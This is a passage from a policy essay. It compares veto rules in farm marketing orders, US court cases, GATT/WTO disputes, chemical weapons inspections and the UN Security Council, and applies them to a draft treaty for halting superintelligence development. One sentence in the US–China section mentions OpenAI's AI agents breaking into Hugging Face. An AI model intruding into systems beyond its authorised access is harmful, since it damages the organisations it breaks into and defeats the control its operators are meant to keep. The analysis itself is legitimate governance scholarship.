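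The default also affects how much a farmer's veto is worth. In 2025 the department changed the price formulas in all 11 federal milk orders, after USDA's *Milk in the Northeast and Other Marketing Areas; Uniform Pricing Formula Provisions* (2025) reported a two-thirds vote for the changes in each. Some farmers disliked the new allowances for processors' costs, but Texas Farm Bureau's *Referendum passes in all 11 FMMOs* objects that, under the department's reading of the law, a "no" vote would have abolished the whole order instead of keeping the old formula. Farmers could reject the change only by giving up their protection, so the votes are weak evidence that they liked the change.

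### Approving a rule and making one

The US Constitution limits how far Congress can hand its power to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers and miners set working hours for the entire industry and minimum wages for their districts. A mine owner who rejected the rules faced a prohibitive tax and couldn't sell coal to the government. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave power over an "unwilling minority" to competitors instead of officials, whom the law presumes to be disinterested. The objection resembles Coke's complaint about the physicians in Bonham's Case. *A modest revision of accepted wisdom* (2017) notes that the Court based its objection on due process, which protects people from arbitrary government, rather than the separation of powers.

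Three years later, in *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), the Court upheld a law that also depended on a private vote. The law provided for federal inspection of tobacco before auctions, but the Secretary of Agriculture could require it at a market only if two-thirds of the growers voting agreed. In Oxford, North Carolina, the department sent out more than 8,600 ballots, and 1,782 of the 1,896 growers who replied in the main count were in favour. Oxford's warehouse owners had to obey the rule but had no vote, and they argued that a small group of growers was making law for them.

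The Court disagreed because Congress had written the rule itself and only made its use depend on a vote. Growers could accept or refuse inspection, but they couldn't write different terms and impose them on the warehouses. In *Rock Royal* the Court applied the same reasoning to the milk order. Congress could have imposed the order without a vote, so it could also let farmers vote on it first.

This distinction is sound, but it doesn't make a vote fair. The Dairymen's League was a milk handler, and it campaigned for an order that required ordinary dairies to pay farmers a uniform price but exempted cooperatives. The Court refused to examine why farmers voted as they did, and said that even an order that gave cooperatives a monopoly wouldn't break antitrust law. A group that can only approve or reject a rule may still gain a good deal if the rule burdens its competitors. The main protection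 against this is an official who writes the terms independently, after a public hearing.

A long dispute over Amtrak, the national passenger railway, tested the same distinction. A 2008 law told Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration to jointly write performance standards, which could expose freight railways to investigation for delaying Amtrak's trains. If the two couldn't agree, an arbitrator could impose standards. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that Amtrak counted as part of the government for this purpose, which seemed to answer the objection that the law gave power to a private company. But the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in 2016 that the law still violated due process, because Amtrak had a financial interest in regulating companies it competed with for track. In 2018 the same court removed the arbitration clause and let the rest stand, so Amtrak could still refuse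 to agree to a standard but could no longer get one over the agency's objection.

*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned a private company that advises a regulator. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telecoms companies contribute to a fund that subsidises phone and internet service, and the private company, a nonprofit, forecasts how much the fund will need. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement because the FCC appoints the nonprofit's board, can revise its figures and makes the final decision. But a figure counts as approved if the FCC doesn't change it within 14 days, so the agency stays in control only if its staff check the figures in time. The FAA also had the final decision on the 737 MAX, but that authority was of little use when its officials didn't understand MCAS.

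These cases protect more firmly against halting AI development wrongly than against failing to halt it when necessary. Congress probably couldn't let a majority of AI developers order a competitor to stop, because that would closely resemble the coal law. It probably could require developers' consent before a government halt takes effect, because *Currin* and *Rock Royal* allow Congress to attach conditions to its own rules. The judges did not have to decide whether such a veto would be wise.

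### Who loses when farmers refuse

The best defence of the farmers' veto is that the order is meant to help them. The Act aims to raise farmers' incomes by making their markets more orderly. If farmers wrongly reject an order, they bear most of the loss through lower or less stable prices. In the formal model, by contrast, the developer with a veto bore only 5 per cent of the harm.

Suppose an order would raise farmers' income by $50m a year and cost them $10m a year in fees and unsold crops. If farmers reject it, they forgo a net $40m a year, so they have good reason to consider the evidence carefully. Outsiders don't need to overturn a mistaken vote to protect themselves. A minority of farmers may still suffer from the majority's choice, but they share the same market and can try to win the next vote.

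The same reasoning can justify a veto for people whom a rule directly restricts. Under a separate law, the Secretary had to impose national limits on tobacco sales when supplies grew too large, but the limits lapsed if more than a third of the growers voting opposed them. The Supreme Court upheld this law too, in *Mulford v. Smith* (1939). The limits applied to the growers' own sales, and if the growers cancelled them, the glut would lower their own prices.

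The processors' veto over canned and frozen fruit is harder to defend. If processors refuse an order that would help growers, the growers lose income and the processors may save money. Processors may have the veto because of what they know about their factories, but it could equally be because they lobbied well.

The most obvious problem with the system is that consumers have no vote, even though they may pay more when an order restricts supply or raises the price of milk. Suppose an order gives farmers an extra $50m a year by making shoppers pay $70m more. Farmers will approve it, although farmers and shoppers together are $20m worse off. Shoppers can't easily turn to the courts either, since the Supreme Court held in *Block v. Community Nutrition Institute* (1984) that consumers can't challenge milk orders there. They have to rely on the Secretary, who must sometimes consider the public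 interest when setting milk prices but whose main task under the Act is to help farmers.

This is a strong objection to treating farmers' approval as proof that an order is good, but a weaker objection to their veto. Consumers lose money when farmers approve an order and the Secretary agrees. A veto usually spares them the higher price. The exception is an order that mainly improves quality, because farmers could deny consumers that benefit by refusing to pay for it.

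### When outsiders bear the harm

The case for the veto disappears if a rule mainly protects other people. If Congress had limited tobacco sales to protect smokers' health, it would have made no sense to let growers cancel the limit, because they would have protected their own income while smokers bore the harm. The growers would have known as much about tobacco and the limit would have cost them as much, but their refusal would no longer have been a decision about their own welfare.

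An AI halt is like the health rule because it would mainly protect people outside the company. The farm system therefore gives little support to a developer's veto, though it shows that a veto can work well elsewhere. A developer is more like a handler. The government asks handlers to agree first, but can overrule them if it explains why the rule is necessary.

Developers could reasonably vote on matters that affect mostly themselves, such as a compulsory levy for joint advertising. Makers and importers of paper packaging held such a vote in July 2025. USDA (2025) reported that 26.47 per cent of those eligible to vote, representing 9.61 per cent of the volume, wanted to continue their promotion programme. It needed a majority on both counts. If rejecting it was a mistake, the companies would sell less packaging. A fund to test AI models for dangerous abilities would be different, because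 developers could save money by ending tests that protect everyone else.

Even asking for agreement first, as the law does with handlers, could take too long in an emergency. Hearings on the New York milk order began on 16 May 1938, and the order took effect 108 days later, on 1 September. Farmers could live with low milk prices for another summer, but an AI training run might finish in that time.

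## Whether a state can block a finding against itself under a treaty

Nobody can overrule the United States or China the way the Secretary of Agriculture could overrule the milk dealers who rejected his order. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and those states decide whether a member accused of breaking it can vote on the accusation. This matters for AI because only an agreement between states could stop frontier development everywhere, and the members it would need most are the United States and China, which are also the countries most able to break it.

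The table compares the rules of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), its successor the World Trade Organization (WTO), the Chemical Weapons Convention and the UN Security Council.

| Decision against a state | What it takes to stop the decision | Can the accused state do this alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Trade ruling under GATT | One member objects | Yes |
| Trade ruling under the WTO, from 1995 | Every member objects, including the winner | No |
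| Trade ruling under the WTO since December 2019 | The loser appeals | Yes |
| Inspection of a suspected chemical weapons site | 31 of 41 council members vote no within 12 hours | No |
| UN sanctions or military action | One permanent member votes no, or fewer than nine of fifteen members vote yes | Only if it is a permanent member |

### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for controlling atomic energy to a new UN commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic plant and license and inspect the rest. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the plan grew out of a report shaped mainly by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Baruch added a demand for swift punishment of violators.

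Under the UN Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could veto such a punishment. In the speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch insisted that there "must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" on atomic energy. He wanted to remove the veto only in this field, mainly because the response to a violation would have to be fast. A country that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret.

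The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, countered within days. Smith (1946), in a telegram to Washington, described his proposal as a ban on producing and using atomic weapons, with the destruction of existing stocks. Only the United States had such weapons, and Baruch had offered to dispose of them only once the control system was working, so the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors while its rival was still armed.

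Gromyko rejected the American plan on 24 July. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) explains that the new body would have decided by majority vote, outside the Security Council's control, and that the United States could count on the majority. His objection had merit, because without its veto the Soviet Union would have been judged by its rival's friends, which is close to what Coke objected to in Bonham's Case. Time's *international faces to the sun* reported that some other delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

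The commission adopted the plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, New York Herald Tribune, 1946). Gromyko still argued that removing the veto violated the Charter. The plan then went to the Security Council, where he could use the veto it was meant to restrict. The negotiations stalled, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

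Stalin might well have rejected the Baruch Plan even without its veto clause. The documents in UMD Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that he and his foreign minister, Molotov, doubted whether an agreement was possible or even desirable. The Soviet Union was also already working on a bomb.

### How the loser's veto left trade law and came back

Under GATT, which took effect in 1948, a panel of experts heard each trade dispute and wrote a report. The report became binding only if the members adopted it by consensus, so the losing country could block it. In 1993 and 1994, panels found that European rules on importing bananas broke the agreement, and the European Community blocked both reports.

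Governments used this power less often than one might expect. The legal scholar Robert Hudec, who studied GATT's disputes up to 1989, found that most valid complaints still led to at least a partly satisfactory result. A country that blocked a ruling might later need its opponent to accept one, as Vermeule's tennis players rely on each other's line calls. But the system was weakest in the disputes that governments cared about most.

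From 1995 the WTO reversed the default, so that members adopted a ruling unless all of them agreed not to, and the winner was unlikely to agree. Europe therefore could not block a 1997 ruling against its revised banana rules. The ruling was binding, but nobody could make Europe change its rules, and it didn't fully comply. In 1999 the WTO authorised the United States to retaliate with tariffs on $191.4m of trade a year, and the main parties settled only in 2009.

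The WTO also created an Appellate Body of seven members, three of whom heard each case. Its members served four-year terms, and appointing them still required a consensus. The United States blocked one reappointment in 2016 and all new appointments from 2017. By 11 December 2019 only one member was left, too few to hear a case.

A country that loses a World Trade Organization (WTO) dispute can again block the ruling against it. The WTO can't adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending, and the body that hears appeals has no members, so an appeal can stay pending indefinitely. Indonesia appealed in December 2022, after a panel ruled against its ban on exporting nickel ore, and the United States did the same the next month over its steel and aluminium tariffs.

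American officials of both parties complained that the Appellate Body invented obligations that members had never accepted, treated its earlier decisions as binding and missed its 90-day deadline. These complaints deserved an answer, but changing the rules would have required other countries' agreement, and the United States could block appointments alone. Arizona's governor tried to use the same hidden veto through appointments against the state's electoral commission, on a much smaller scale.

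A small rule change would have stopped the United States from emptying the WTO's appeals body. Judges at the International Court of Justice stay in office until their seats are filled. With that rule at the WTO, the United States could have blocked new members, but the existing ones would have stayed. The European Union, China and others set up a substitute appeals system in 2020, but it binds only those who join, and the United States has not joined.

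### Inspections that the suspect cannot vote on

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a *challenge inspection* of any site in another member's territory. Under Article IX, the convention's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it finds the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the treaty. Stopping it requires a three-quarters majority of all the council's members, and neither the state that requested the inspection nor the state to be inspected takes part in the decision.

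The council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. If 30 members oppose an inspection and only nine support it, the inspection still goes ahead. By contrast, under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never come into force, an inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the council's 51 members vote for it, so a suspected state could escape inspection because members stayed away.

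The inspected state can protect legitimate secrets, but it cannot refuse the inspection altogether. It can cover sensitive equipment and negotiate over which rooms the inspectors enter. It has up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site, and they can watch the exits while they wait.

The 1998 law that Congress passed to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. The treaty contains no such exception, so refusing on those grounds could put the United States in breach, but inspectors who were turned away could do little about it.

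Nobody has tested either rule, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 28 years. The American government has repeatedly accused Russia of keeping a chemical weapons programme, and Britain blamed Russia for the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, yet neither government requested a challenge inspection in Russia. A request can expose the accuser's intelligence and lead the accused state to request an inspection in return. If inspectors find nothing, the suspect looks innocent. The threat of inspection may have deterred some violations, but there is no way to tell how many.

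Members have still made findings against a state that objected. In 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the convention's staff identify who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. The investigators concluded in 2020 that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks, and in 2021 members suspended Syria's voting rights. Syria and its ally Russia opposed these steps but couldn't block them.

### The veto in the Security Council

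Russia had been able to block an earlier investigation of the same war, a joint inquiry into chemical attacks in Syria, because that inquiry depended on the Security Council. Russia vetoed its renewal in November 2017.

Article 27 of the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on settling it peacefully. The rule doesn't apply to votes on sanctions or military force, so a permanent member can still veto the measures that would harm it most. Members have rarely applied even this limited rule.

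In February 2022 eleven members of the UN Security Council supported a resolution demanding that Russia withdraw from Ukraine. Three abstained, and Russia vetoed it. The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, passed a similar resolution by 141 votes to five, but its resolutions on such matters aren't binding.

The great powers' best argument for their veto is that overruling one of them might start a war between nuclear-armed states. That is a good reason to be careful about authorising force against Russia, but a much weaker reason to let Russia stop an inquiry into the facts.

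### A draft agreement to prevent superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the full text of a possible AI treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work on the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. They admit that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt the treaty.

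The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the size at which the FRONTIER Act would begin to cover a model. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need permission. Governments would also have to monitor any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. AI companies would have no vote on the ban, the permissions or the monitoring.

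Under the agreement, a technical body would track chips, approve training methods and monitor permitted training. An Executive Council would supervise it, with the United States and China as its only members at first. The council would decide by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions.

These vetoes do harm in some cases, but they help where the default is to stop, because a veto then keeps the work stopped. Both countries would have to agree to raise the training limit permanently, so neither could weaken the ban alone. American and Chinese inspectors would also both have to approve each medium-sized training run in writing before it could start.

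Suspected violations are different. Suppose an informant tells American officials about a secret data centre in western China. The United States could ask for a challenge inspection, but the Executive Council would have to approve it by consensus, and the articles on the council and on inspections don't require the suspected state to recuse itself. China could therefore block the inspection, as the United States could if the data centre were in Nevada, but Brazil would have no vote if it were in Brazil.

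Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets an inspection proceed unless its council votes to stop it. Their draft instead requires the council's approval and lets the suspected state take part in the decision. They chose a small council because both countries are indispensable and fewer members can change the rules faster. Excluding the suspected state alone wouldn't solve the problem, because the accuser would then be the only one deciding on a council of two. The draft's limit of 20 inspections a year in any country would prevent some harassment. A larger council, or a neutral panel that could stop only abusive requests, would be fairer.

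China could also block a finding that it had violated the agreement. If the technical body ordered China to pause a training run, China could veto the order.

The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries other ways to get information. Members promise to offer asylum to whistleblowers and not to interfere with each other's spy satellites. The technical body must also pass everything it learns to both countries, so vetoing an inspection wouldn't hide what the other side already knew.

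### Acting without the council

The draft lets a country take "Protective Actions" on its own if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. These actions include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and, as a last resort, bombing data centres. The acting country must explain publicly what it is doing and when it will stop. Other members promise not to retaliate against a measured action.

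This power bypasses the suspect's veto, but it is subject to the unilateralist's curse. Suppose twenty countries could carry out such an attack, and each had a 1 per cent chance every year of wrongly concluding that one was necessary. If their mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one mistaken attack would be 18 per cent a year. The Executive Council would review each attack afterwards, but the United States or China could block a finding that its own attack was unjustified.

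Scher and colleagues argue that countries would take such actions anyway if they felt threatened, and that writing the conditions down makes abuse less likely. They cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, whereas bombing a data centre in China or the United States could start a nuclear war. The two countries most capable of building superintelligence would therefore also be the hardest to stop.

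The draft has the same weakness as the WTO, in that one country can block appointments. The Executive Council appoints the head of the technical body for four years and adopts the budget, both by consensus, so either country could leave the post empty or refuse to fund inspections. Keeping the incumbent and last year's budget in place until the council agreed on replacements would remove much of this power.

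### Leaving the agreement

A member could withdraw from the agreement by giving 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During those 12 months, it would have to give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently inoperable. After leaving, it would still not be free to build superintelligence, and others could attack it if it tried.

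A small country might comply with a finding against it, but the United States or China might keep its chips and dare the other to respond. North Korea, which was far weaker than either, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb despite sanctions.

Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out of the draft. The two countries could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chip clusters, or they could build chips that stop working unless several countries regularly renew a licence. A country that wanted to break the agreement would then need the others' help to keep its computers running, so its refusal to cooperate would stop the work instead of prolonging it. But a fault, a hacker or a political quarrel could also shut down harmless services, which makes this hard to ask of any government.

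PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, proposes an agency that would approve large training runs under a treaty signed by every UN member, but it doesn't specify how the agency would vote. Requiring every signature would also give each member a veto over the treaty itself. If each of the 193 members were 99 per cent likely to sign, independently of the others, the chance of all of them signing would be about 14 per cent.

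### What the United States and China have agreed

Actual negotiations are far less ambitious. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, their governments announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither arrangement lets one country inspect the other or stop its work, so neither country has anything to veto yet.

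The channel could still help. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Beijing would want to know quickly whether it was an attack or an accident. But someone first has to notice and report the incident. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that both governments would need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for notifying each other. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked how the text defines an incident and who would handle communications on each side.

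Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions autonomously (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In the vaguer Chinese account, Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

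Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails". Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained by 28 November how the military pledge would work. Each country will presumably judge its own compliance.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's remote access to advanced chips, and Bessent said afterwards that the United States "must stay ahead". The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

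### Would powerful states join without a veto?

The usual objection to a treaty without vetoes is that the most important countries would refuse to join. At the conference that completed the UN Charter in 1945, the great powers told smaller countries that there would be no Charter without the veto. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' preview of the Shenzhen talks, thinks any AI arms control treaty is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". If governments won't accept even a treaty that lets them block findings, it may seem pointless to demand one without that power.

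Powerful countries have joined treaties that don't let them block findings against themselves. The United States and the European Community had each blocked rulings under GATT, but in 1995 both accepted the WTO's dispute rules, which removed that power. All five permanent members of the Security Council joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which none of them can vote on an inspection of its own territory.

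Great powers have been willing to give up a veto over findings so long as they could limit the consequences. A country can leave the WTO with six months' notice, and if it stays and ignores a ruling, it faces only tariffs. The United States also kept the power over appointments that it later used to disable the WTO's Appellate Body, and it wrote its own exception to chemical weapons inspections.

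These examples may also be weak precedents for AI because less was at stake. Losing a trade dispute does little harm to a large economy, and the main military powers had other weapons when they agreed to destroy their chemical ones. Governments see AI as a possible source of lasting military and economic dominance, which makes it more like the atomic bomb in 1946. None of these treaties removed a great power's veto over something it considered that important.

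Verification is another obstacle. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that Washington wouldn't accept a freeze if it couldn't confirm that Beijing was observing it. The article argues instead for measures that help each country whatever the other does, such as human control over lethal force and crisis hotlines. These are roughly the measures Trump and Xi have chosen, and they wouldn't halt any training.

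Scher and colleagues reply that frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which governments can find and monitor. They concede that this advantage may not last, because better methods have cut the computing needed for a given ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a task that once needed 16 chips would need less than one after three years. The draft therefore also restricts research, though inspectors would find it much harder to detect a few people working on an algorithm than a data centre.

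When compliance is hard to verify, letting a suspected country veto inspections is more dangerous, because a country that can't check on its rival has more reason to cheat first. But both countries then also have a reason to give up the veto. A Chinese government that feared a secret American project would gain as much from the right to inspect a site in Nevada as it lost by opening one in western China.

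A treaty could remove the veto over inspections and findings while leaving each government to decide how to respond. The great powers accepted roughly this arrangement for trade and chemical weapons. The treaty would need rules that keep inspectors in office and paid when a member refuses to appoint or fund them. It could still let a country leave, as long as the limits on training applied throughout the notice period. A twelve-month notice period would be about four times as long as a ninety-day training run, so the other members would have time to react before the country could lawfully start one.
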